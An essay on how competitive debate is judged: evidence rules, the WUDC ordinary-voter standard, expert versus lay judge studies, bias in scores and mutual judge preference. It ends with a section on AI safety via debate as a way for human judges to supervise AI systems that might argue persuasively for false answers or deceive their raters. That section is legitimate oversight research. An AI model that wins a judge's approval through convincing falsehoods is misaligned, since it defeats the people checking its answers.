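In a separate statement of ethics, the association discourages teams from trading evidence files. It holds that students who rely on commercial handbooks, coaches' research or "evidence traded among programs" fall short of its goals for their development. The statement sets no specific penalty for trading files, so a team that shares work and checks the quotations runs little risk.

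The by-laws date from April 2022, before chatbots came into general use, but their definitions already cover the most obvious misuse of AI. A debater who reads from an article a chatbot invented has used fabricated evidence, even without knowing it. Competitors must also provide enough detail for someone else to find the original quotation, which is a good way to catch an invented one.

The evidence policy applies to material that debaters present as published fact or opinion, so text that a debater openly credits to a chatbot is harder to classify. Arguments written by an AI system would conflict with the statement that students must do the main work of argument and research themselves, but a judge would have trouble detecting them. A student who uses AI to search thousands of real articles for the one sentence that supports a weak claim, then quotes it fairly, does not violate the evidence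 policy.

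## Parliamentary debate and the ordinary-voter standard, 1980s to today

Several American reform formats recruited lay judges to keep debates intelligible. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC, or Worlds) kept its experienced judges and told them to think like well-informed voters with no specialist training.

Students have competed at Worlds in British Parliamentary debate since 1981. Judges worked largely from custom for more than thirty years. The organizers of the 2015 championship in Malaysia compiled the first edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, partly because newcomers without expert coaches could not easily find out what judges expected. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and has amended it since, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia. WUDC's *Training Resources* include a five-module course for new judges. WSDC, the world championship for school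 teams, gave its judges the same ordinary-voter standard in 2023.

### Four teams and fifteen minutes

Organizers announce a new motion fifteen minutes before each round. The two members of a team may confer only with each other, and the 2015 rules normally allowed no electronic device except a stopwatch or an offline dictionary. Four teams then debate, two on each side, in seven-minute speeches.

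| Team | Speeches | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1st and 3rd | Define the motion and argue for it |
| Opening Opposition | 2nd and 4th | Answer that case and argue against the motion |
| Closing Government | 5th and 7th | Add new material for the motion, then summarize |
| Closing Opposition | 6th and 8th | Add new material against the motion, then summarize |

During the middle five minutes of a speech, debaters on the other side can offer "points of information", which are comments or questions lasting up to fifteen seconds. The speaker decides which to accept.

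A panel of judges ranks the teams from first to fourth, and the teams earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The judges compare their rankings, try to reach a consensus in about fifteen minutes, and vote only if they cannot agree. A panel could put Opening Government first, Closing Government last and both opposition teams in between. Such a ranking is even less informative about the motion than a policy debate ballot, because neither side has won.

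### The ordinary intelligent voter

The 2015 edition asked judges to imagine an "ordinary intelligent voter" with no settled opinion on the motion. This voter reads newspapers often and in depth, but not technical journals. The voter knows that Syria is in the Middle East and that Russia is a major oil producer, but not how the Iraqi government is moving its troops. The voter can understand complex ideas once somebody explains them. A speaker who mentions the Laffer curve, an economic theory about tax rates and revenue, without explaining it should get no credit for it, even from a judge who studied economics.

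William Hawley Davis had proposed something similar a century earlier, with jurors from the audience who would reason as the public ought to. At Worlds, experienced debaters fill that role. WUDC also warned judges not to reward irrational rabble-rousing on the condescending assumption that ordinary people would fall for it.

The ordinary-voter standard was meant to stop results from depending on who was judging. A tabula rasa judge pursues the same goal by setting aside personal beliefs, but the ordinary voter still brings common knowledge to the debate.

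### How judges treat a false claim

Under the 2015 rules, judges gave some credit to any unrebutted claim that was not wildly implausible or contradictory. A seriously implausible claim provided weak support at best, but judges could not disregard it completely if nobody had answered it. A team facing a case built entirely on such a claim was supposed to answer it.

The World Universities Debating Championship told judges to treat an unanswered argument as no more true than it was when the speaker made it. A weak argument therefore stays weak even if nobody answers it, whereas judges following "tech over truth" would accept it as fact.

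That difference would probably change the result of the invented nuclear round. People who follow the news generally know that nuclear power is low-carbon, so an unsupported claim that reactors emit more carbon than coal plants would count for little, even if unanswered. The affirmative would keep most of its only advantage.

The negative would do better to argue the longer version of the claim, that mining and enriching uranium uses fossil fuel. Even the engineer would have to give this some credit unless an opponent answered it, because a newspaper reader may not know how small those emissions are. Under this standard, judges can therefore reject obvious falsehoods but not those that take expertise to recognize.

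Judges also have to decide what counts as obvious. *Parliamentary Debating*, an essay by an Indonesian judge who had studied law, describes a 2006 debate in which a team said that cutting carbon emissions in one country would not reduce global emissions. The opponents did not respond, but the judge penalized the team because she thought any reasonable person would see the mistake. The team felt she had interfered too much. It may have had a defense, since factories can move abroad when one country restricts emissions, but the judge would have been wrong to make that argument for the team.

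At a 2011 tournament, an Indonesian judge heard a team claim that without a prenuptial agreement, a court would have no basis for deciding a dispute. He knew Indonesian courts could draw on customary law, Islamic law or the civil code, but he disregarded this knowledge because it was specialist.

Later in the tournament he used another test, asking which team had given better reasons for its version of the facts. One team claimed that the defense lawyer alone bears the burden of proof in a criminal trial, so a dishonest lawyer could always get a client acquitted. Its opponents replied that a highly qualified judge would see through the lies. He thought both claims were ridiculous and credited neither. The opponents also mentioned that there would be a lawyer on the other side. This was close to the truth, since there is a prosecutor, but they did not explain why it mattered. He slightly favored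 the first team because it had given an argument for its false claim, even though its opponents had come closer to the truth.

### Tactics for winning over the voter

The first speaker defines the motion, and the other teams normally have to accept the definition, so the opening team has a reason to choose an easier question. An Indonesian judge recalls a school practice debate on whether to imprison Soeharto, Indonesia's former president, in which the government team defined "Soeharto" as a pedicab driver who had committed a crime.

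WUDC prohibited definitions that contradicted the motion or excluded many of the cases it covered, which debaters call squirrels. For example, a team could not interpret "allow prisoners to vote" as covering only those with less than a week left to serve. Teams also could not limit a general motion to one convenient country.

Less extreme versions are harder to stop. A team could sometimes limit a motion to Western liberal democracies, and judges were supposed to question a definition only if another team challenged it. The challenge had to come from the next speaker or through a point of information, and it took time away from substantive arguments. WUDC therefore advised teams that it was often better to debate even an invalid definition than to challenge it. An opening team can narrow the motion just enough to help itself without making a challenge worthwhile.

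Teams also try to make their opponents prove more than they have to. A government team may demand that the opposition solve the problem, although the opposition only has to show that the policy is a bad idea. WUDC told judges that a team could not create such an obligation just by asserting it.

Debaters prepare without a library or internet access, and judges are supposed to use only common knowledge, so nobody may be able to check a speaker's claims. Suppose a speaker says that a small country's emissions rose after it built a reactor, because the government kept old coal plants open to pay for construction. The story is coherent, and perhaps nobody in the room knows anything about that country. Opponents can argue that one country proves little, but they cannot show that the story is false. An honest speaker is limited to real examples they can remember.

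WUDC asked debaters to explain their examples and told judges to discount any they only named. This helps against name-dropping, but speakers can explain an invented example as easily as a real one.

Some organizers show an information slide, a short text of background facts, with the motion. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Shengwu Li argued for these slides and Stephen Llano against them. A slide can give everyone the same starting facts, but it can't cover every example the debaters might bring up.

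A closing team has to support its side and also outperform the opening team on that side. It can do this by adding a new argument, or by explaining an existing one so much better that the judges give it the credit. Contradicting the opening team, which debaters call knifing, earns little or no credit. A closing speaker who realizes that the opening team relied on a false statistic therefore has a reason not to correct it. The speaker can say "even if that figure is wrong" and offer another argument, but plainly correcting the figure will usually hurt the team's chances more than it helps them.

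Speakers can also use points of information strategically, refusing questions from a strong team and accepting one from a weaker team. WUDC told judges to watch for this, but said that ignoring a team could be acceptable if the other team on its side had contributed more.

Some teams never get a fair chance to answer each other. Opening Government, for example, finishes speaking before Closing Opposition begins, so it can respond only through points of information. In these cases, WUDC told judges to estimate how well an argument would have withstood a reply, but only as a last resort, because doing so requires them to supply some of the reasoning themselves.

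Since teams cannot research a motion in advance, they prepare stock arguments that work for many motions. A 2010 article in Monash Debating Review teaches debaters to build cases from "first principles" when they lack detailed knowledge of a topic. They learn to find logical flaws without knowing any facts about the issue, and to identify the concepts on which the two sides disagree.

WUDC allowed general arguments as long as they were relevant. In a debate about invading North Korea, an opposition team could argue that war is always wrong, and the government would then have to explain why practical benefits mattered. This is a reasonable way to discuss principles, but on a question that depends on facts, a well-practiced argument about the dangers of state power may sound better than an improvised one from someone who knows the subject.

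### Why American parliamentary debate sped up

The National Parliamentary Debate Association runs another version of parliamentary debate for American colleges. Its debaters also get the motion shortly before the round and do not read cards. Even so, its national circuit adopted fast speech, topicality arguments, conditional positions and kritiks, much as policy debate had.

Two teams compete in each round, and many of the circuit's judges are coaches or former debaters who keep a detailed flow and treat dropped arguments as conceded. They may also decide the whole round on a theory argument. This judging helps explain why a team can gain by making many short arguments, even with no cards to read.

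At Worlds, judges did not reward teams simply for making more arguments, and they gave almost no credit for a single unexplained sentence. Breaking a rule never automatically put a team last, so an argument about the rules could rarely decide a round alone. Judges from several countries also had to be able to follow every speech. Debaters could still benefit from talking faster, because they could fit more explanation into seven minutes, but only while the whole panel understood them.

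Many policymaker judges tolerate conditional positions until late in a debate, but few parliamentary judges do, according to *Adaptation To Adjudication Styles In Debates And Debate Education*. Parliamentary judges also give more weight to moral principles and emotional appeal.

Japan's national high school champions had as little as five weeks to adapt to a different judging standard before their world championship. Teams had won at home by calculating costs and benefits, but their coaches now trained them to defend ethical principles and avoid offensive wording. The students found the new judging vague and frustrating for about two weeks. Afterwards they spoke more carefully, for example by not assuming the offender's sex in a debate about marital abuse, but their choice of arguments changed less. The paper relies mainly on the coaches' observations, and travel and contact with foreign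 students may also have contributed to the change.

### Expert and lay panels at the same debates

If Worlds judges think like ordinary voters, their decisions should resemble those of intelligent people who have never debated. Researchers tested this in 2014 at the Hobart and William Smith Round Robin, an invitational tournament in New York State. Sixteen strong teams competed in 20 preliminary debates over five rounds, and each team met every other team once.

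The 16 expert judges were unusually strong. Thirteen had judged elimination rounds at Worlds, five of them in the semifinals or finals. For comparison, the researchers recruited 40 staff, faculty and high-achieving students with no experience of competitive public speaking. They received about thirty minutes of instruction and watched the debates in panels of three. Like the experts, they each wrote down a ranking before conferring. Each panel then agreed on a final ranking without consulting the other panels.

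The researchers measured the difference between two judges' rankings by counting the pairs of teams that the judges ordered differently. Four teams make six pairs, so the difference can range from zero to six. For a panel, the researchers added the differences between judges A and B, A and C, and B and C.

| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closing Government | Opening Government | Closing Opposition | Opening Opposition |
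| B | Opening Government | Closing Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Opposition |
| C | Opening Government | Opening Opposition | Closing Government | Closing Opposition |

In this made-up example, judges A and B disagree on two pairs, A and C on three, and B and C on one, so the panel scores 6. The maximum is 12, because three judges can split at most two to one on each of the six pairs, which produces two disagreements per pair.

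| Measure | Expert panels | Lay panels | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average initial disagreement, from 0 to 12 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Share of team pairs on which two judges disagreed | 33% | 36% | 49% |
| Panels scoring 10 or 12 | 18% | 28% | – |
| Average change from a judge's first ranking to the panel's final one, from 0 to 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | – |

The second row gives each average as a percentage of 18, the number of comparisons a panel produces. Before discussion, two experts on the same panel disagreed about the order of two teams roughly a third of the time. No expert panel began in complete agreement.

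The gap of 0.6 between expert and lay panels was not statistically significant. The study was small, with usable initial rankings from about 17 expert panels and 25 lay panels, so the margin of error on the gap is roughly two points in either direction. Experts may agree noticeably more than lay judges do, or slightly less. The researchers had expected a larger gap.

Experts changed their rankings significantly more than lay judges did during discussion. The rankings alone cannot show whether this was because experts noticed more when they compared notes or because lay judges were quicker to compromise.

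Expert and lay panels reached fairly similar final decisions. In 44 percent of comparisons, their decisions were identical or differed on only one pair of teams, and in another 28 percent they differed on two pairs. They never differed on more than four. Five debates had enough recruits for two lay panels, which differed from each other by an average of only 0.8 pairs.

But small differences added up. If the lay panels had decided who advanced, two of the four finalists would have missed the final, finishing eighth and ninth. The experts' top team would still have finished first, and the other finalist would have qualified on a tiebreak. A team's five-round total differed by an average of 2.6 points between the two sets of judges, when the average total was 7.5.

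Both groups of judges tended to rank Closing Opposition high and Opening Government low, the lay judges more strongly. The same pattern appeared in seven years of results from the round robin and at the 2014 Worlds in Chennai. Since the lay judges had no debating background, the preference probably comes from the positions themselves. Closing Opposition gives the last speech, which nobody can answer, and Opening Government has to commit itself before hearing any opponent.

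This preference also shows why agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Two panels can agree because both recognized the better argument or because both were swayed by whoever spoke last. The debates had no known correct answers, so the researchers could measure only how closely the judges agreed with one another. To test whether either group favored true claims, the researchers would have needed disputes whose answers they knew and the judges did not.

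The results give some support to the idea that experts can judge like educated outsiders, but only in an elite tournament. Most experts probably knew who the debaters were, while the lay judges did not. The lay judges were also instructed to reject any claim an ordinary educated person would reject, even if no other team had answered it, which gave them more freedom than WUDC gave its judges a year later. Sam Block, the editor of an earlier volume of Monash Debating Review, argued in it that tournaments should not use lay judges. The 2014 results show that lay judges would have picked different winners, but not that they would have picked worse ones.

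### Who gets higher scores

Judges at Worlds also score each speaker from 50 to 100, with 75 as the intended average. In the 2013 issue of Monash Debating Review, Emma Pierson analyzed 35,062 of these scores from the 2013 Worlds and every European championship between 2001 and 2013. On average, men scored 1.2 points higher per round than women. Over nine preliminary rounds, a gap of that size would add up to about 22 points for a team of two, and Worlds uses speaker scores to separate teams with equal records.

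Men had attended more championships on average, and each additional year of experience was associated with about 1.8 more points per round. Pierson found that experience probably explained only part of the gap between men's and women's scores. Women scored 0.6 points above their own tournament average in debates on gender-related motions, perhaps because they knew more about those subjects or because judges considered them more credible.

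Pierson found signs of bias in the judges as a group, though each had scored too few speakers for her to identify any individual as biased. Seventeen of them had judged at both 2013 championships, and those who favored one sex at the first tended to favor the same sex at the second. At the European championship, 20 percent of judges showed a statistically significant preference for men or women, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. She considered this evidence much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, and recommended experiments that change the speaker's sex while keeping the speech the same.

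Other articles in the issue examined discrimination over language and whether judges favored debaters from their own region. The journal's editor wrote that the research showed geographical bias. The ordinary voter is not supposed to come from any particular region, and WUDC told judges to ignore a speaker's accent unless they could not understand the words.

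## Choosing judges and adapting to them, 1990s to today

Worlds tells all its judges to think like the same ordinary voter. American tournaments mostly let judges set their own standards, and many also give teams a say in who judges them. A team can then win more often by adapting to the judge it gets, or by getting a judge who already likes the way it debates.

### From strikes to mutual preference

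The simplest way for a team to influence which judges it gets is a strike, which keeps one judge out of its debates. Ranking every judge gives a team more control. Jim Menick, who coached at a New York high school for 20 years, explains in Rostrum's *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (2013) how Lincoln-Douglas tournaments came to do this. At first the tab room, the staff who pair teams and assign judges, sent the judges they thought best to the most important debates. Some tournaments then averaged ratings from all the teams, so the majority's preferences determined everyone's judges.

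Under mutual preference judging, each team sorts every judge into tiers, usually from 1 (best) to 6 (a strike), and each tier holds a fixed number of judges. The tab room then looks for the highest-ranked judge whom both teams put in the same tier.

Suppose two schools that debate fast, North and South, rank a small pool of eight judges. Each school puts two judges in each of three tiers and strikes the other two.

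| Judge | Background | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Debated nationally until last year | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | Coaches a fast college team | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | Former debater who likes kritiks | 2 | 3 |
| Dev | Coaches high school policy debate | 2 | 1 |
| Elena | History teacher who has judged for years | 3 | 3 |
| Farid | Lawyer who debated in the 1980s | 3 | 2 |
| Grace | Engineer and parent, judging for the first time | Strike | Strike |
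| Hugo | Parent who judges occasionally | Strike | Strike |

Only Ben has a 1 from both teams, so he judges them if he is free. But other teams probably want him too, and the tab room first assigns judges to the "bubble," the debates between teams that will miss the elimination rounds if they lose once more. Debates between teams that are already out come last.

If Ben is at a bubble debate, the tab room could pick Elena, whom both teams ranked 3, but both teams would have to slow down and explain more. It could instead pick Ana or Dev, whom both teams ranked higher, but one team would like the judge more than the other would. Coaches argued for years about which choice was fairer.

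Grace and Hugo will not judge either team. If most teams rank the way North and South do, Grace and Hugo will spend the tournament judging teams that have no chance of advancing. Grace would be good protection against the false carbon claim in the invented nuclear round, because she knows that reactors emit less carbon than coal plants and, as a newcomer, may never have heard that a dropped argument counts as true. Even if South ranked her 1, North's strike would keep her from judging the round. Each team has a veto, so a judge who is hard on false claims can judge a round only if the team that wants to make those claims agrees.

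### How often debaters get their favorites

Menick's *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* (NDCA, 2014) covers 2,928 preliminary debates at four large tournaments. Debaters could give a 1, the top rank, to only 18 percent of the judges, but both sides had given their judge a 1 in 87 percent of debates and a 2 in another 5 percent.

It takes surprisingly little agreement to produce such numbers. The tournaments had eight to ten judges in each tier, so a typical pool had about 50. If two debaters each picked nine favorites at random, the chance of having none in common would be

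(41/50) × (40/49) × … × (33/42) ≈ 14 percent

Two debaters who picked their favorite judges at random would share at least one 86 percent of the time. That judge might be busy in another room, so real debaters probably agreed more than random ones would. But the count doesn't show that they agreed on who judges well.

It does show how rarely debaters had to face a judge they disliked. Both sides had ranked the judge 3 in only 4 percent of Menick's debates. A year earlier, in 2013, he had predicted that debaters would have to learn to adapt again. When mutual preference was new, mostly fast teams from the national circuit filed rankings. If only one debater in a pair had filed, the tab room followed that debater's list, so fast teams often got their favorite judges against slower, traditional teams. Tournaments then asked coaches to label their judges as circuit, traditional or newcomer, so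 that teams could rank judges they had never met. Menick expected that once everyone filed, fast and slow debaters would meet before judges neither side liked much.

### What debaters change after reading a paradigm

Teams need to know something about judges to rank them. The National Debate Tournament once assigned three people to produce a booklet of judging philosophies, according to its *Standing Rules of the NDT Committee*. Judges now post their philosophies, called paradigms, on Tabroom, the National Speech & Debate Association's website for managing tournaments. The site held 47,000 paradigms in 2023.

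James Fishback, a former high school debater and coach, describes in *At High School Debates, Debate Is No Longer Allowed* (The Free Press, 2023) how a student learns her judge's name a few hours before a round and looks up the judge's paradigm on her phone. The preferences below come from real judges quoted in Fishback's article and *Judge Philosophies*, and I have applied them to the nuclear round.

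| What the judge wants | What a team might change |
|---|---|
| Clarity over speed, and an explanation of how each argument wins the debate | Speed: the negative presents two disadvantages instead of three and explains them more fully |
| Will vote on a complaint about conditional positions if the other team answers it badly | Type of argument: the affirmative adds the complaint when the negative offers a proposal it may abandon |
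| Good evidence from qualified sources | Evidence: the negative drops the carbon claim, or looks for an expert who supports it |
| Rewards debaters who know the literature behind a kritik | Vocabulary: the negative criticizes the plan in the terms of a theorist the judge has read |

Only the request for qualified sources makes the false claim less useful. Adapting to a judge becomes technique when a team chooses its claims by what the judge likes to hear, whether or not they are true. Explaining more to a judge who knows less is not technique, since any good speaker does that for a listener.

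Judges also change their minds. Corbit reports that the 2014 championship of the Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA) began with more than 100 different paradigms, which judges could edit during the tournament. Supporters say that adapting to so many judges makes students intellectually flexible. Corbit thinks it mainly teaches them to do whatever wins.

### How winners become judges

Many judges were debaters until recently. Tabroom has a setting for "first-year outs", people in their first year of judging after high school, and tournaments can let teams strike them without counting it against the teams' limit on strikes. At the college level, the National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026) require a school to provide 13 rounds of judging for each team it enters. Every judge must already have judged at least nine debates on the season's topic. The nine-debate requirement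 ensures that judges know the subject, but it also excludes experts who are willing to judge for only one weekend.

In Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate* (2023), Maya Bodnick, a former parliamentary debater, describes how adapting to judges can spread a style. Debaters who enjoyed kritiks went to college, stayed on as judges and coaches, and said in their paradigms that they liked kritiks. Younger debaters then learned kritiks to win, and some of them became judges too. Thousands of students also watch recordings of the Tournament of Champions, a leading national high school contest, and copy what succeeds there.

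Students who dislike the winning style may quit before they are old enough to judge. Matthew Adelstein, a former policy debater, makes a similar argument about politics, saying that judges tend to share the bias of earlier judges because they are the people who "survive" it (*Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a 2023 podcast from the free speech organization FIRE).

Mutual preference probably strengthens the cycle. Teams give high rankings to judges who reward their style, so those judges decide the important debates and other teams study the results. The cycle would work equally well for any style, including slow speech.

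A league can also break this pattern by changing its judges. In 2019, members of a high school parliamentary league elected a board that opposed critical theory. The board chose national championship judges who would not vote for such arguments, and kritiks became less common in the format. Bodnick reports this as a success, though the board replaced judges who favored one kind of argument with judges who refused it.

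### The 2014 final

Oklahoma and Towson met in the 2014 CEDA final to debate legal limits on the president's war powers. They mostly argued about racism in the United States instead, and Oklahoma's speeches included rap. Towson won by seven votes to four and became the first team of two Black women to win the title.

The eleven judges had published very different paradigms. One would take on whatever role the two teams agreed the judge should have. Another welcomed performances that had a purpose and supported an argument. A third wanted debaters to give reasons for their claims, but was not persuaded by appeals to "objective rules." Corbit concludes that judges like these invite debaters to make up the rules as they go along.

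That is plausible, since both teams could see that leaving the resolution would not automatically make them lose the debate. But Corbit sometimes stretches the evidence. One judge promised to prioritize "high quality evidence" and, unless instructed otherwise, to dismiss arguments that the evidence did not support. Corbit takes this as encouragement to read as much evidence as possible. It looks more like a reason to leave out weak evidence, and a judge who kept that promise might well have rejected the false claim about reactors.

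Critics circulated a video of the final and complained that the debaters spoke too fast and strayed from the topic. Some claimed that the judges had voted for Towson because of race. CEDA's president, Paul Mabrey, replied that arguing about the rules is what makes debate innovative, and called on members to counter racist attacks on the debaters with messages of support. Corbit objects that Mabrey treated critics as bigots and did not answer their academic complaints. Four of the eleven judges had voted against Towson, so experts who knew the style were divided too.

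### Do rankings exclude people or secure good judges?

The National Debate Tournament's 2020 history describes college debate in the 2010s as sometimes feeling like "two parallel activities." Some teams argued about policies, disadvantages and counterplans, while others argued about identity and political engagement and challenged policy debate itself. According to the same essay, some people came to see mutual preference judging as a way to exclude perspectives and to protect policy teams from judges who would make them consider the wider implications of their arguments.

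A University of Vermont team used this complaint as an argument in a debate. Its coach had noticed that teams often ranked women and judges of color lowest. When an opposing team at a Harvard tournament argued on behalf of women of color, the Vermont debaters, Taylor Brough and Khalil Lee, demanded to see that team's judge rankings. They won the debate and later the CEDA championship. University of Vermont's *Debate Disruptors* quotes their coach as saying that many teams changed their rankings to avoid the argument, but it gives no figures for how common such rankings were.

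Teams that didn't debate in the traditional policy style could still win under preference judging. Two of them, Emporia State in 2013 and Rutgers-Newark in 2017, were the first two teams to win both national college championships in the same year. They were able to get judges willing to vote for them, but their wins don't show what happened to judges whom most teams ranked near the bottom.

The main argument for rankings is that they produce competent judges. Menick argues that debaters know from experience who judges well, and that a tournament they have paid to attend should not let its staff's prejudices decide who judges them. Since both sides rank the judge equally, any bias should even out. In a later blog post, *Every tournament seems to have its own situations that arise* (2016), he adds that two opponents who both give a judge a 1 can't both expect a guaranteed win, so their rankings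 must reflect a taste in style.

This is a good answer to the charge that teams choose judges who favor them personally, but it doesn't address a bias that both teams share. If North and South both like judges who treat dropped arguments as true, the judge they agree on will be fair to both teams and will still accept the false carbon claim.

Some tournaments limit what teams can choose. *Handling mandated judge preferences* (2015) describes one where every team had to rate five designated judges as 1s, in addition to ten of its own choosing. The tab room sent those five judges to bubble debates first. FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging* describes a high school league's 2024–25 pilot that requires teams to rate at least half the judges "good" and lets them strike no more than a tenth, which makes it much harder for a team to keep debating before the same few judges.

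### Judges with political conditions

Fishback's article became the center of a dispute in 2023 because it quoted judges who promised to vote against certain political positions. One, a former national college champion, called herself a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist and wrote that she would never vote for the argument that capitalism is good. Another threatened to stop the round and give the loss to anyone who described immigrants as "illegal". Fishback argued that such paradigms teach students to avoid defending capitalism or Israel, and that students lose before they speak if the tournament assigns them a side the judge has promised to vote against.

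This is the old problem of judges who voted for the system of government they preferred. Evidence also matters to whether capitalism reduces poverty, and a judge who has ruled out one answer beforehand can't weigh that evidence.

The National Speech & Debate Association replied that it trains judges to decide a round on the arguments students made in it, not on personal beliefs. It added that the paradigms on Tabroom express their authors' opinions, and that schools can read them before hiring anyone. This was true, but the association did not commit to removing a judge whose paradigm contradicted that training.

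Nobody has published a reliable count of such judges. The Free Press claimed in a follow-up article that there were "hundreds" with an explicit left-wing bias. Even 900 would be only about 2 percent of the 47,000 paradigms on Tabroom, but that total may include people who no longer judge, and politically committed judges may be more common at major tournaments. Adelstein told FIRE that he knew of perhaps one paradigm biased toward the right and dozens biased toward the left. His account suggests that most of the bias is toward the left, but it doesn't show how many judges are biased.

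On the same podcast, Fishback cited a much higher figure from Bodnick's research, that three out of four judges at the most prestigious national tournament would seriously consider critical arguments unrelated to the topic. But a judge who is willing to hear a kritik may still be willing to hear its opponents, and even a tabula rasa judge with no political commitments would hear both.

Bodnick also watched recordings of semifinals and finals at the Tournament of Champions from 2015 to 2023. Critical theory came up in about two-thirds of the policy debates, nearly half of the Lincoln-Douglas debates and 12.5 percent of the Public Forum debates. A negative team often presents several positions and keeps one, so critical theory can come up in a debate without deciding it. The Public Forum figure is especially weak because it represents at most three debates, since two semifinals and a final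 each year would make no more than 27 in total. A reader of Slow Boring pointed out that at least two of the 2016 debates were probably missing.

Another reader, who had competed at the same tournament before kritiks became so popular, doubted that debate had been better then. He recalled that teams in his day won by linking any policy to the larger death toll, usually through a nuclear war.

Fishback had a stake in the dispute, because he had left the association in 2019 and founded a rival league, but his examples are real quotations. Where tournaments let students rank judges, an announced bias does less damage than a hidden one, because students can strike the judge. Adelstein lost his last high school debate in 2022 after his opponents argued that a tweet of his made him a bad person. According to Fishback, the judge's paradigm contained no warning.

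### Bias in the results

Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, looked for other kinds of bias in results from the Tournament of Champions from 2004 to 2009. To separate bias from skill, they used teams' results against common opponents. If A beat B and B beat C, for instance, A should normally beat C. They found that a team's region and assigned side affected who won, but found no bias by sex.

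Other researchers have found that men win more often than women. Trice (2001) studied college policy debate, where men outnumbered women three to one and made up four-fifths of the judges in the debates he analyzed. Men were 7 percent more likely to win an extra debate. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* used results from 89 national tournaments between 2011 and 2016 and found that women were about 4 percentage points less likely than men to win a preliminary debate. With six preliminary rounds per tournament, that is roughly one fewer win every four tournaments.

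Differences in experience may explain part of these gaps, as with the speaker scores at Worlds. Pierson, who studied those scores, also found that women were more likely to return to the championship when their university's delegation included more women. If the same is true in American debate, a shortage of women competitors in one generation would leave fewer women to judge the next.

None of these studies measures political bias or whether judges favor true claims. Researchers could test for political bias by using Tabroom results to compare how often each side of a topic wins before judges who put political conditions in their paradigms and before judges who don't.

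### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The split between styles continued in the 2025 National Debate Tournament final. Kansas proposed a carbon tax on luxuries such as private jets and superyachts. Binghamton argued that Kansas's way of debating ignored the marginalization of Black people in debate and in society, and asked the judges to impose a "luxury tax" on the Kansas debate program instead. Binghamton won 3–2, according to the National Debate Tournament's *2025 NDT Alumni News*.

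Even finalists this different had to debate before the same panel. Under the current rules, teams in the elimination rounds rank all the judges, and at least the 20 lowest on each list count as strikes. The tab room uses the rankings to propose nine judges for a debate. Each team's coach must approve at least seven, so the two coaches together can reject at most four, which leaves at least five.

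Public Forum, which its founders designed to be judged by ordinary citizens, is also beginning to use judge rankings. Menick wrote in 2014 that its judges were assigned at random, but the FGCCFL pilot includes Public Forum, so teams there can now strike some of the parents and neighbors whom the founders wanted debaters to persuade.

In December 2025 the National Debate Tournament banned teams from using private preference data to predict who would judge them. It also banned them from running a parallel copy of the tournament with help from the companies that supply its scheduling software. Offenders can lose their place in the tournament. It is unclear from the rule whether any team had done this, but a team that knows its likely judge early can start changing its arguments while its opponents are still waiting for the announcement.

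## Competitive debaters in the first tests of AI debate, 2018 to 2023

Unlike tournament organizers, the researchers who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems needed the judge to reach the right answer. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, and a rater who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, suggested that a second AI system could help the rater by attacking the first one's answer.

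### The 2018 proposal

In their game, two AI agents see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Both agents can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as programs had recently learned to play Go. Developers need the debates only for training, and afterwards the model can answer without debating.

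AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a model trained to win will learn that lying loses. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, asks whether it holds for statements that nobody can easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

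Unlike students at a tournament, the agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

### Following one dispute to the bottom

Irving and colleagues also rejected the rule that contest debaters must answer every argument. In their game, exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win.

In the invented nuclear round, a judge using a flow would check whether the affirmative had answered all three of the negative's arguments. Under the 2018 proposal, the affirmative could ignore the budget and the spent fuel and attack only the carbon claim. The negative might point to the fossil fuel used to mine and enrich uranium, and the affirmative would reply that the amount is small. The two sides would disagree about a single quantity, which the judge could look up in a published table. If the negative was wrong about it, it would lose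 the debate, even if its budget argument was good.

A rule that one exposed falsehood loses the debate removes much of the reward for spreading, because a team that makes 49 arguments gives its opponents 49 chances to catch a false one.

The rule is harsh on honest mistakes, though, and it works badly for subjects where conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, because an opponent can always find fault with one of them. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak one only if the debater had overstated it. They also expected some judges to find the rule unintuitive and to keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the same debater had misled them about another.

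Narrowing a dispute also lets a short debate settle a large question. Suppose an agent claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. Its opponent asks how many of them are no greater than 10. If the agent says five, that count is wrong, because there are four. If it says four, it must claim five between 11 and 20, where there are also four. Each further question halves the range, until the judge has to check only one number. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty steps.

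Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an enormous amount of time. Irving's team offered the result as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect. In the proof, the honest debater may need to carry out that enormous calculation to know which half contains the error. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable number of steps.

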